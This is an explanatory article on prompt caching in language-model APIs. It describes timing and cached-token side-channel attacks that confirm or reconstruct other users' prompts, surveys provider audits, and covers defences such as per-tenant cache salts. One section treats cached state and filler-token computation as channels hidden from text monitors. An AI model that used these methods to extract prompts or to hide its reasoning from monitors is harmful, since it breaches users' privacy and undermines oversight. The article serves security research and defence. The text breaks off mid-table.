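# Cached attention state in language models as a hidden channel and a security surface

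## How attention caching works and what it exposes

A key-value cache (KV cache) stores the intermediate results a language model computes from a text, so that the model does not have to recompute them for each new word it writes. Companies that sell access to models through an application programming interface (API) often keep the cache after a request ends and reuse it when a later request begins with the same text. This practice, called prompt caching, makes replies faster and cheaper. It also leaves a large amount of data derived from customers' prompts on the companies' servers, in a form that people cannot read like a log file. Security researchers have studied what outsiders can learn from prompt caching. People who work on the oversight of AI systems worry that a model's internal state may carry information or reasoning that never appears in the text they check.

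### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Llama 3, Meta's family of openly downloadable models, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and a token of English averages 3.94 characters, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model converts each token to a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and has 32 layers. In each layer, an attention step lets each position in the text draw information from other positions, then a second step transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program that runs the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats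 the process.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, around this attention step. At each position $i$ the layer multiplies the incoming vector by three matrices, whose contents come from training, to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Loosely, the query describes what information would be useful at position $i$, the key describes what position $i$ has to offer to other positions, and the value is the content on offer. The layer compares queries with keys and uses the results to take weighted averages of the values:

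$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the vectors of all positions, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. For a single position in a text-generating model, the same thing written out is

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{t\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

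The condition $j\le i$ makes the attention causal, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of zero. Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel.

### Why earlier keys and values never change

In the first layer, the key and value at position $i$ depend only on token $i$ and its position. The layer's output at position $i$ is an average over positions 1 to $i$, so it depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. The second layer computes its keys and values from that output, so they also depend only on those tokens. The same reasoning applies to every later layer. Appending token $i+1$ therefore doesn't change any earlier key or value.

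A model can compute the key and value for each token once, store them, and reuse them at every later step. It doesn't need to store the queries, because it uses each query only at its own position.

The later text can also belong to a different request. If two prompts share their first thousand tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are the same in both, so a server that has kept them from one prompt can start work on the other at token 1,001. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026), a proposal for storing an assistant's old conversations as caches, gives the conditions under which a restored prefix (the unbroken run of tokens from the start of a prompt) is mathematically identical to a recomputed one. The complete token prefix must match, including any fixed instructions. The model's weights, attention masks and position settings must be the same, position numbering must continue from where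 the cache ends, and the stored numbers must not have been compressed or pruned.

Under ideal arithmetic, reusing cached attention state gives exactly the same result as recomputing it, but real processors round, so actual systems match only up to rounding. Anthropic promises in its developer guide, *Prompt caching*, that customers get a response identical to the one they would get without caching. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, found small discrepancies in an OpenAI model that converts a text to a single vector. When they sent the same text repeatedly, the noticeably faster responses differed from the normal ones by about $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ in each coordinate. They suspect that the server stored its cache at lower precision.

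A prompt can reuse cached text only up to the first token that differs. Gu and colleagues give the example of a server that has cached "The quick brown fox jumps". A prompt that begins "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse four words, but one that begins "A quick brown fox jumps" can reuse none, though it also differs by a single word. In the first layer, only the changed word has a new key and value. But that new value enters the averages at all later positions, so every later key and value also differs from the second layer upward. Inserting a word changes the later keys even in the first layer, because it shifts every token after it and most current models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on position. Developers who put the current time at the top of a prompt therefore prevent the rest from being reused when the time changes. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't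 Break the Cache*, deliberately prevented reuse by placing a unique random string at the start of each prompt, which gave them an uncached baseline for their measurements.

Some research systems reuse fragments from the middle of a text. They patch the result by recomputing part of it or changing how the model numbers positions. Kfir and Kfir point out that such reuse is not guaranteed to match a fresh computation.

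### One request from arrival to eviction

vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving models, and its *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how a server hashes a prompt. The server divides the prompt's tokens into blocks, 16 tokens each by default, and computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each block. Different data will almost never have the same hash. Each hash covers the block's tokens and the previous block's hash, so a match on the third block implies a match on the first two. The hash can also cover extra items, such as a cache salt, a value that a customer adds so that only requests carrying the same value can match.

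The server looks up these hashes in a table of stored blocks and reuses the longest run of matching blocks from the start of the request. Finding a match is called a cache hit, and finding none is called a cache miss. The server can reuse only full blocks. In vLLM's example, which uses blocks of four tokens, a request shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one, but the server reuses only eight because only two of the third block's four tokens match.

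Next, during prompt processing, or prefill, the model computes keys and values for all remaining prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. The delay between sending a request and receiving that token is the time to first token (TTFT), which a cache hit shortens. The model then generates the rest of the reply one token at a time. Each step adds one key and one value per head in every layer and reads the whole cache so far. When a new block fills up, the server also adds its hash to the table, so the cache covers the reply as well as the prompt. This is useful in a conversation, where the next request contains the previous reply.

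When the request ends, the server marks any of its blocks that no other request is using as free, but does not erase them. They join the back of a queue, where a later request with the same prefix can still reuse them. When the server runs short of space, it takes the least recently used block from the front of the queue. After this eviction, the block's cached contents can no longer be reused. Until then, one person's prompt can speed up another person's request.

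Commercial services follow the same principle with coarser matching. Anthropic's system stores an entry only at marked points in the prompt, under a hash of everything up to that point. The hash covers descriptions of the tools the model may use, then system instructions, then messages. According to OpenAI's guide, its system searches eligible points from the longest prefix to the shortest, and the cache holds "key-value (KV) tensors, not the tokens themselves" (tensors are arrays of numbers). Neither company caches very short prompts, and each sets its own cache lifetimes and prices.

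Caching can shorten the time to first token (TTFT), but the effect varies with the model and with what is cached. Lumer and colleagues ran research agents with 10,000-token system prompts on four commercial models, with 40 sessions for each setting. With the best caching strategy for each model, TTFT fell by between 6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 31% (GPT-4o), and costs fell by 41% to 80%. Caching the full context increased GPT-4o's TTFT by 8.8% on average. Network delay and server load also affect TTFT, so a single fast reply is weak evidence of a cache hit.

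*KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) analysed traffic at Alibaba's cloud service and calculated that a cache of unlimited size could supply 62% of the blocks in a consumer workload and 54% in a business one. Nearly all of those hits came from the same user's earlier requests. The traces come from one provider, in late 2024 and early 2025, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, keeping users' caches separate should reduce reuse only slightly.

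Operators also have reasons to keep caches longer. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a consumer chat workload from the same cloud service, discarding entries after one idle minute would preserve only 22% of the cache hits within a conversation, because people stop to think. Serving systems increasingly move caches from the graphics processor's memory to ordinary memory, solid-state disks and remote storage, which puts copies in more places.

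### How large the cache is

The reason for spreading it out is size. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{bytes}=2\times L\times n_{kv}\times d_h\times w\times s$$

The 2 stands for keys plus values, $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads in each layer, $d_h$ the length of each vector, $w$ the bytes per number and $s$ the number of tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, and a width of 4,096 divided among 32 attention heads, which makes 128 numbers per head. At the usual 16-bit precision each number takes 2 bytes. For Llama 3.1 8B that gives

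$$2\times 32\times 8\times 128\times 2=131{,}072\ \text{bytes per token}$$

The cache for a 5,000-token prompt thus takes up 655 million bytes (about 0.66 GB). At 3.94 characters per token, the prompt is roughly 20,000 characters long, so the cache is about 33,000 times larger than the text.

The cache would be four times as big if each of the 32 attention heads had its own keys and values, but Llama 3 lets groups of four heads share one set. Other designs save more memory. DeepSeek-V2 stores a compressed vector per layer in place of full keys and values. According to *Minima-KV* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B keeps a cache that grows with the text in only 16 of its 64 layers, and the other 48 keep a state of fixed size. The figure below leaves out this fixed-size state.

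| Model | Cache per token (bytes) | Cache for 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 0.66 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 327,680 | 1.64 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69,120 | 0.35 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65,536 | 0.33 GB |

*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators almost always process, move and store the cache unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow replies too much. OpenAI is at least a partial exception, since it says the tensors it keeps in local storage are encrypted.

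### Four exposures

This stored state has four separate problems that are easy to confuse. They involve different people, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

A customer with an ordinary account can use timing to test a guess at someone else's prompt. The customer sends the guess and measures the time to first token (TTFT). If the reply starts unusually fast, someone probably sent the same prefix a short while ago. The customer learns only whether the guess matched and never gets access to the stored tensors. If the provider reuses caches only within a single user, workspace or organization, the method can work inside that isolation boundary but not across it. Some services also report how many tokens came from the cache, so the customer can check a guess without timing the reply. OpenAI warns developers about "cache-hit probing" among the users of a single application.

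Reading or altering the cache directly requires access to the machines or the storage. Luo and colleagues show that an adversary who holds both the cache and the model's weights, such as the company running the service, can reconstruct the user's prompt. The tokens and the weights determine the keys and values, so an adversary with both can test whether a candidate text matches the cache. Someone who can write to the storage could also alter the keys and values used in processing later tokens, which could change the reply while the logged prompt stayed the same. Separating customers' caches from one another does not protect against someone who can read the memory.

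The cache covers the whole prefix, and a user or auditor may have seen only part of it. OpenAI's prefixes begin with a hidden system message, and Anthropic's can include blocks of the model's reasoning from earlier turns. To someone who reads only the visible conversation, this is a hidden channel, a path by which information affects later behaviour without appearing in the text. The conditions that Kfir and Kfir list suggest that a complete log of tokens would remove this channel, because while they hold, everything in the cache can be regenerated from the weights and the log. The channel remains if the log is incomplete, or if the cache differs from what its tokens would produce because someone has edited it or spliced it together from other texts.

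Even with a complete log, a text monitor, which reads only prompts, written reasoning and replies, can miss some of a model's computation. The tokens determine the internal state, but they need not show what the model worked out along the way. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, inserted meaningless filler tokens, such as rows of dots, between a question and the place for its answer. On small systems of equations, this raised the accuracy of the open model DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61%. The researchers could decode the intermediate values from the model's internal numbers at the positions of the dots, but a text monitor would have had only the dots to read. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports gains from filler in another large model, Qwen3-235B, but also a multiplication test on which filler made of animal or colour names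 reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

Hidden computation of this kind happens within a single request. It doesn't require an attacker or a second customer, and it would continue even if every provider turned off prompt caching. It is limited by how much work a model can do between readable steps, which researchers measure as opaque serial depth.

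## What response times reveal about other people's prompts

An outsider needs only an ordinary account and a clock to time replies. How much they can learn depends first on how much a cache hit shortens the time to first token (TTFT).

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated the saving for a model with 7 billion parameters. Such a model needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations to process one token, and an A100, a common data-centre graphics processor, performs at most 312 trillion per second. If the token's keys and values are already in the cache, the processor only has to read about 524,000 bytes from memory, at 1.5 trillion bytes per second:

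$$t_{\text{miss}}\approx\frac{14\times10^{9}}{312\times10^{12}}\ \text{s}\approx 0.045\ \text{ms},\qquad t_{\text{hit}}\approx\frac{524{,}288}{1.5\times10^{12}}\ \text{s}\approx 0.00035\ \text{ms}$$

A hit therefore takes less than a hundredth of the time of a miss. But the time saved on one token is under a twentieth of a millisecond, far less than the ordinary variation in network delay. On a thousand tokens, it is about 45 milliseconds. An outsider can therefore detect whether a long text is in the cache much more easily than whether one further word is. This difference explains most of the disagreement among researchers about how serious the problem is.

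The estimate is roughly right. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, ran a model of about this size on an A100 with a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens. The TTFT was 149.6 milliseconds without a cached prefix and 32.8 with one, a difference of 117 milliseconds. The formula, which assumes perfect use of the processor, gives 95.

### What a hit implies

A customer can learn about other people's prompts from a fast reply only if they share a cache. Gu and colleagues distinguish three levels of sharing. With per-user caching, a request can match only the same user's earlier prompts, so a cache hit reveals nothing about anyone else. With per-organization caching, a hit shows that someone in the organization recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The risk is small because the organization chooses its members, but a chief executive's prompts may contain business data that other employees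 should not see. With global caching, the earlier prompt could have come from any of the provider's customers.

A cache hit never identifies the sender, but it can still be useful. Song and colleagues give the example of a law firm whose document processing reveals its role in a merger before the merger is public. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling* that a hit on a supposedly leaked system prompt would show that the leak was genuine.

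Separating caches by account does not protect users who share an account. Many applications send all their users' requests to the provider under the developer's own key, so one account can cover thousands of people. Song and colleagues built a document summarizer that worked this way on the API of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They gave the attacker, an ordinary user of the application, a list of 200 documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. The attacker tried to tell from response times which of them another user had uploaded. The answers were right 89% of the time on average, with a false-positive rate of 5%. DeepSeek keeps its customers' caches apart, but both users were sending requests through the developer's account. The attacker needed the full text of every document beforehand.

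### Cached-token counts

Some APIs report cached-token counts, which are a cleaner signal than response times because network delay doesn't affect them. Gu and colleagues found no significant difference between DeepSeek's response times for cache hits and misses, even though the reported counts confirmed that they had produced hits. The counts also let them verify that DeepSeek isolated its cache by user.

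Hiding the time difference therefore stops only part of the leak. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) propose delaying suspicious replies until they look like cache misses, but they state that leakage through token counts is outside the defence's scope. A service that reports no token counts may still leak through timing.

The timing signal can also come from requests other than the probe. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) showed on their own vLLM server that one probe could reveal whether a known text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache, because if it was, requests queued behind the probe also finished sooner.

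### Recovering prompts in the laboratory

If a cache hit confirms a guess, a long series of guesses might reconstruct a text the attacker has never seen. Several research groups have tried this in controlled settings. InputSnatch, an attack by Zheng and colleagues (2024), works against vLLM, which matches whole blocks of tokens. The attacker must already know the prompt's template and guesses only the entries that fill it in. Addagada cites success rates of 62% for diseases and 13.5% for descriptions of symptoms. Researchers tested three other attacks, Early Bird, PromptPeek and OptiLeak, on SGLang, an open-source serving program that can match prefixes one token at a time. All three use a second language model to propose likely next tokens, so the attacker need not try the whole vocabulary.

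In the Early Bird experiments, the attacker was on the same local network as the server, which ran a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Song and colleagues drew 200 target prompts from a collection of more than 350,000 synthetic system prompts and let the attacker train the guessing model on the rest. With a single measurement per token, the attacker recognized 88% of cached tokens and mistook 10% of uncached tokens for cached ones. With ten measurements per token, the figures were 99% and 0.3%.

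The whole attack recovered tokens with 89% accuracy, lower than its detector's, and needed about 111 queries per token. It rarely got far into a prompt. Over the 100 prompts where it did best, it recovered an average of 11.58 tokens, about an opening clause, and at most 81. Song and colleagues attribute this limit mainly to the guessing model. They stopped after 80 attempts at any one position, and an attacker who used a better model and made more attempts would get further.

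The Early Bird paper also reports 81.4% accuracy against a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and reuses them when a new question resembles an earlier one. A semantic cache holds no attention state, so this figure is not a result about KV caches.

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that relies on the order of replies. When several requests are waiting, SGLang can serve the one with the longest cached prefix first, so the order shows the attacker which guess matched. The attacker no longer has to measure differences of fractions of a millisecond. But a server that handles requests in the order they arrive does not produce this signal.

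Wu and colleagues tested the attack on Llama 2 13B with one A100. They report average success rates of 99% when the attacker knew the prompt's template and wanted the user's entries, 98% when the attacker knew the entries and wanted the template, and 95% when the attacker knew neither. These rates include partial recoveries. Without background knowledge, the attack recovered the complete text of 899 of 1,000 simple instructions, 120 of 153 role-playing prompts and 56 of 180 fill-in templates from a commercial marketplace. If only complete recoveries counted, the average success rate across these three sets would be about 66%.

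The number of requests an attacker needed depended heavily on what the attacker already knew. An attacker who knew the fitness template needed only 60 requests to learn the user's sex, age, weight and height. Without background knowledge, an attacker needed 4,093 requests to find the first piece of the word "Frankish" in a history question, and 1,200 requests were not enough to find the first piece of a Turkish sentence that a user wanted translated. Common words such as "how" and "the" took few requests. Names and personal details, which are usually what a user would want to protect, were the hardest to guess.

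Wu and colleagues obtained these figures with only one other user on the server. In a separate test, they simulated a busier service in which each user sent 40 requests every three hours. The length of the recovered text held steady up to about 200 users, then fell because other people's requests filled the memory. Together, 200 users send less than one request per second, which is light traffic for a commercial service, though with a larger cache the attack would still work under heavier traffic.

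*OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a better guessing model reduces the attacker's effort. The attacker knows the victim's field and trains the model on public questions from it. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter model before and after this training, on two sets of medical questions and one of financial questions.

| Test questions | Success within 1,000 requests | Success within 10,000 requests | Average requests per token |
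|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical) | 37% → 55% | 95% → 99% | 42.0 → 21.6 |
| PubMedQA (medical) | 3% → 31% | 68% → 94% | 628.5 → 208.7 |
| FinanceBench (financial) | 2% → 90% | 54% → 100% | 240.8 → 19.3 |

OptiLeak's headline result, a 12.48-fold reduction in requests per token, comes from FinanceBench. On the medical sets, the reductions were about twofold and threefold. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the more consistent language of the financial questions. A guesser trained on finance needed 54% more requests per token on PubMedQA's medical questions than one with no special training. OptiLeak therefore shows that earlier estimates of the number of requests needed were too high for an attacker who knows roughly what people are asking, such as an employee probing a hospital's shared model. It provides little evidence about an open service where people ask about anything.

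Addagada warns against comparing success rates across such papers unless the attackers have the same goal and the same prior knowledge. Early Bird's 89% is a success rate per token, PromptPeek's 95% is the share of prompts recovered at least in part, and OptiLeak's figures measure success within a fixed number of requests.

### The 2024 audit of 17 providers

Gu and colleagues instead tested commercial services over the internet, asking only whether each service cached prompts and which users shared the cache. They controlled both the "victim" and the "attacker" accounts.

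Their null hypothesis is that the API does not cache prompts at the level of sharing under test, meaning that the service stores nothing from a victim's prompt that affects the TTFT of any later prompt from the attacker. They collected response times under two conditions. For a miss, they sent a fresh random prompt. For an attempted hit, the victim sent a random prompt one or more times, and the attacker then sent a prompt with the same beginning. If the null hypothesis is true, both conditions produce only misses, and the two sets of times come from the same distribution.

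Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random upper-case and lower-case letters separated by spaces, which made it 5,000 tokens long. The chance that two such prompts share even their first 15 tokens is below $10^{-25}$, so other customers' traffic could not produce a false hit. Gu and colleagues collected 250 response times per condition, in random order.

They compared the two samples with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. Let $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ be the share of replies in the hit condition that arrived within time $t$, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ the same for misses. The test statistic is the largest lead that the hit condition has at any time:

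$$D^{+}=\max_t\left[F_{\text{hit}}(t)-F_{\text{miss}}(t)\right]$$

The test converts $D^{+}$ into a p-value, the probability of a lead at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. For two samples of 250, the usual large-sample approximation is

$$p\approx\exp\left(-2\,(D^{+})^2\cdot\frac{250\times250}{250+250}\right)=\exp\left(-250\,(D^{+})^2\right)$$

Gu and colleagues required $p<10^{-8}$, and a stricter threshold when they ran several versions of a test. By this approximation, the basic threshold meant that, at some response time, the share of replies already received had to be at least about 27 percentage points higher in the hit condition. Chance differences in server load would hardly ever produce such a gap, so the audit's positive findings are very secure.

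The researchers tested each service in up to four stages and dropped it as soon as they found nothing in a stage. In the first stage, one user sent identical prompts. The other three stages used prompts that shared the first 95% of their tokens and differed in the rest. One user sent them in the second stage, two users in the same organization in the third, and users in different organizations in the fourth. For providers without organizations, the fourth stage used two separate users.

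They detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers and global sharing at 7. For each of the nine models involved, the table lists the widest sharing detected and how many times the victim had to send the prompt before the test at that level succeeded.

| Provider and model | Widest sharing detected | Victim's requests needed | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | Global | 25 | 0.80 |
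| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 5 | 0.84 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 1 | 0.77–0.79 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 5 | 0.70–0.71 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | Global | 25 | 0.78–0.79 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 1 | 0.90 |
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | Global | 1 | 1.00 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | Organization | 1 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | Organization | 1 | 0.79–0.86 |

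OpenAI is among the seven only because of an embedding model, which converts text to a vector. Its chat model shared caches only within an organization. At OpenAI and Azure, the embedding tests succeeded only after the victim sent the same prompt 25 times. Gu and colleagues suggest that these services spread requests over several servers with separate caches. A prompt that a stranger sent only once would have been harder to detect than the label "global" implies.

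Average precision measures how well response times separate the two conditions. Here, 0.5 would be chance and 1 would be perfect. Most values are near 0.8. The fastest replies were almost certainly hits, but many other hits looked like misses. Some of them probably were misses, because they came from a server that had never received the victim's prompt. On Replicate, the exception, every reply in the hit condition was faster than every reply in the miss condition. This follows from its p-value of $8.6\times10^{-150}$, which equals one divided by the number of ways to choose 250 items from 500, the smallest value the test can give with samples of this size.

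In follow-up tests at three of the services, average precision was fairly stable for prompts above roughly 1,000 tokens and fell towards chance as prompts got shorter. Model size made no clear difference. More than half of the APIs in the audit returned the server's processing time, often in undocumented fields, which removes network delay from the measurement.

The negative findings are weaker than the positive ones. The timing test missed DeepSeek's documented cache, so the nine providers where it detected no caching may still have had caches. The finding that Anthropic and OpenAI's chat model did not share caches between organizations is better supported, because both companies' documentation described the same level of sharing that the test found.

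The audit also showed that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose architecture had not been published, must be a decoder if it is a transformer. In a decoder, tokens attend only to earlier ones, so texts with the same beginning can share cached keys and values even if their endings differ. Some embedding models are encoders, in which every token attends to all the others. Changing the end of a text then changes the keys and values at the beginning, which leaves no prefix to reuse. Gu and colleagues got cache hits from prompts with the same beginning and different endings. The returned vector changed with the ending, so the service was not just returning a stored result. This leak reveals the provider's secrets, not a customer's, and a single user can observe it, so isolating customers from one another does not stop it.

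In October 2024, Gu and colleagues reported their results to every provider where they had detected caching, then waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, including switching off cache sharing between organizations and updating documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper came out. Gu and colleagues presented the audit at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, but all of its measurements date from September and early October 2024, so the table does not describe the services today.

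### Early Bird's list of services

Song and colleagues write that popular systems such as Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI share KV or semantic caches, which makes them susceptible to timing attacks. Their table, dated 29 August 2024, lists GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek's chat model, among others, as sharing system prompts and user prompts. This seems to contradict the audit, which found sharing only within organizations for Anthropic and OpenAI's chat model, and only within a single user's requests for DeepSeek.

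The two groups meant different things by sharing. Song and colleagues sent a request to each service, repeated it several times and checked whether the later replies came faster. They describe no second organization in this test, so a service that kept each user's cache separate would still have earned a tick in their table. The table shows which services reused attention state between requests, and the audit shows who could benefit from the reuse. The table's entry for Azure OpenAI comes from documentation about semantic caching, which the audit did not examine.

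Song and colleagues saw faster replies from DeepSeek on repeated requests, but Gu and colleagues found no significant difference there a few weeks later. The summarizer experiment by Song and colleagues used much longer texts than the audit by Gu and colleagues, which would increase the timing difference, but Song and colleagues also report clear differences for requests of 200 to 2,000 tokens. The service may have changed between the two studies. Song and colleagues saw such a change at OpenAI, where the timing difference for GPT-4o mini had become unstable by late December 2024, although the API still reported cached tokens.

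### Later audits

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) repeated the test on three providers in November and December 2025, with 4,096-token prompts, 250 pairs of measurements per setting and the same threshold of $10^{-8}$. With direct access, it found no evidence in response times or token counts that OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks shared caches between accounts. The Fireworks result differs from the one in 2024, though Fahey tested a different model. The OpenAI timing result means little by itself, because timing also failed to detect caching within a single account, where token counts showed it was happening. The absence of cached tokens in OpenAI's test between accounts is stronger evidence.

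The results were different when the same requests went through OpenRouter, a relay that forwards its customers' requests to many providers under its own credentials. Every cross-account request to Groq that returned a count showed a hit. At Fireworks the timing difference was significant ($p\approx4\times10^{-15}$), and at OpenAI 4.8% of cross-account requests hit the cache. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys. The providers were isolating organizations correctly, but they treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one organization.

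Sun and colleagues confirmed this on a larger scale in the summer of 2026, using counts of cached tokens instead of timing. One account sent a long random text, a second account sent the same text, the first repeated it, and the second sent an unrelated text. The researchers counted a result as positive only if the second account's copy showed cached tokens and its unrelated text showed none. They took 28 model names from OpenRouter's weekly usage rankings and found cache reads between accounts for 12 of them. One was negative on the route they tested, 11 gave inconclusive results and 4 went untested. The 12 positive names accounted for about a third of the 28 names' total token volume.

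Neither study repeats the survey of 17 providers. Together they suggest that sharing between strangers had become less common for customers who deal with a provider directly, but had persisted where an intermediary pools its customers. Even with direct access, two teams that used the same conversation identifier appeared to share cached tokens at one provider, which Sun and colleagues do not name. The researchers did not vary the identifier to test whether it was the cause.

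### Confirming a text and recovering one

All of these audits test whether a text that the attacker already has is in the cache. Gu and colleagues also tried to extract unknown prompts from commercial services, token by token, without success. In preliminary experiments, they could not reliably detect whether one additional token was cached, because one token saves so little time. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, a 7-billion-parameter model saves 0.045 milliseconds for one cached token, compared with more than 200 milliseconds for the 4,750 cached tokens by which the prompts in their audit differed.

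The attacker's own request also goes into the cache, which complicates repeating the measurement to reduce noise. A second reply may be fast only because the attacker sent the same guess a moment ago.

Errors also accumulate. Because a hit requires an exact prefix match, one wrong token makes every later guess fail. If each token is correct with probability $a$, and the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of recovering $n$ tokens without a mistake is $a^n$:

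$$0.99^{100}\approx0.37$$

An attacker who recovers each token correctly 99% of the time would recover a 100-token passage intact in about 37% of attempts. At the 89% that Early Bird reports for the whole attack, the chance is less than one in 100,000. These estimates are rough because they assume every token is equally hard to recover, while real errors cluster on rare words. But they show how an attack can have a high success rate per token and still recover little more than an opening clause.

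Gu and colleagues judged the Early Bird attack unlikely to threaten real services. They objected that it ran locally without network delay, that the attacker knew the distribution of the prompts and cleared the cache between measurements, and that it took more than 200 measurements per token. A later version of the Early Bird paper reports a lower figure of 111 queries, and the attacker displaces old entries by sending other requests instead of using a clearing command. For ethical reasons, Song and colleagues did not try this displacement method on commercial services. The objections about the network and the attacker's knowledge of the prompts still apply.

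Since then, Sun and colleagues have recovered a text through a real service. On one production route, they identified eight consecutive words sent from a second account, which they also owned. They read token counts instead of response times and used control runs to separate the victim's traces from their own. Each word was one of four known possibilities, so the whole text held 16 bits of information, slightly less than one token picked at random from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000. This shows that an attacker can chain hits together outside a laboratory, but it falls far short of reading a stranger's private text. Sun and colleagues found that the precision of the counts, request routing, rate limits and budget all affect whether the method works. They caution that none of these is a security control, and a provider could change any of them without considering privacy.

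The danger is greater when most of the prompt is public, because an attacker who knows the opening needs to guess only what follows it. Providers' minimum lengths for caching are little obstacle. Sun and colleagues examined 17 published prompt openings from the coding assistants Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all of them exceeded 1,024 tokens, a common minimum. Addagada considers a bank whose prompts differ only in an eight-digit account number. If the server matches blocks of 16 tokens, guessing a block of unknown free text means searching about $10^{83}$ combinations, which is infeasible, but the account number has only $10^{8}$ possible values. Someone who wants to know whether the bank has just handled one particular account needs only a single request.

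## Defences inside the serving system

The most reliable defence is to prevent one customer's request from matching another customer's cache entry. Making long text harder to reconstruct does not stop an attacker from confirming a single guess.

### Separate caches and salts

An operator can give each tenant (a customer who shares the server with others) a separate cache. On a server that finds entries by hash, a different cache salt for each tenant has the same effect. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models, compares the salt to an invisible first word on every prompt the customer sends. According to vLLM's *prefix caching* documentation, the server adds the salt only to the hash of the first block. Because the hashes are chained, this changes all the later ones too:

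$$h_1=H(\text{salt},\,b_1),\qquad h_j=H(h_{j-1},\,b_j)\quad\text{for } j>1$$

Here $b_j$ stands for the tokens in block $j$ and $H$ is the hash function.

Suppose two clinics, A and B, use the same medical assistant on a server with 16-token cache blocks. The assistant's system prompt is 64 tokens long and fills blocks 1 to 4. Clinic A asks a 40-token question about a patient, which fills blocks 5 and 6 with eight tokens left over. Clinic B then sends its own request. The table shows which of A's blocks the server can reuse for B.

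| What B asks | Full sharing | Full separation | Selective sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question that begins differently | 1–4 | None | 1–4 |
| The same question as A | 1–6 | None | 1–4 |

Under full sharing, B gets an unusually fast reply to the second question only because A has already asked it, so the speed reveals A's question to B. Full separation removes this timing difference, but the server has to compute the system prompt twice. Selective sharing removes it without the extra computation, provided someone has correctly decided where the shareable text ends.

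vLLM added salts because of timing attacks. dr75 (2025), a contributor to the project, submitted the change in April 2025, and a security advisory followed on 28 May. OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, reproduces the advisory. It rates the problem as low in severity, but also reports that a match of eight tokens let an attacker separate hits from misses almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a test ranks a random hit above a random miss, so 0.5 is chance.) MITRE's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), the entry in the public register of software flaws, lists the problem as patched in version 0.9.0. However, the patch only adds an optional field to each request. An operator who upgrades and never sets a salt still runs a cache that all customers share.

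chang-l (2025) proposed the same idea for NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, and Weights & Biases' *prefix caching* guide tells customers of its hosted service how to set a salt themselves. A salt that others can guess gives no protection, since anyone who sends it joins the same cache. Addagada therefore derives each salt on the server, from a secret key and the customer's authenticated identity. On a laptop this took 1.3 microseconds longer than plain hashing.

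The main drawback of separating customers' caches is that the server recomputes text that customers have in common. Yan and Zhang measured the effect on time to first token (TTFT), as did Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao (2026) measured throughput, the amount of work a cluster completes in a given time.

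| Study | Test | Effect of separate caches |
|---|---|---|
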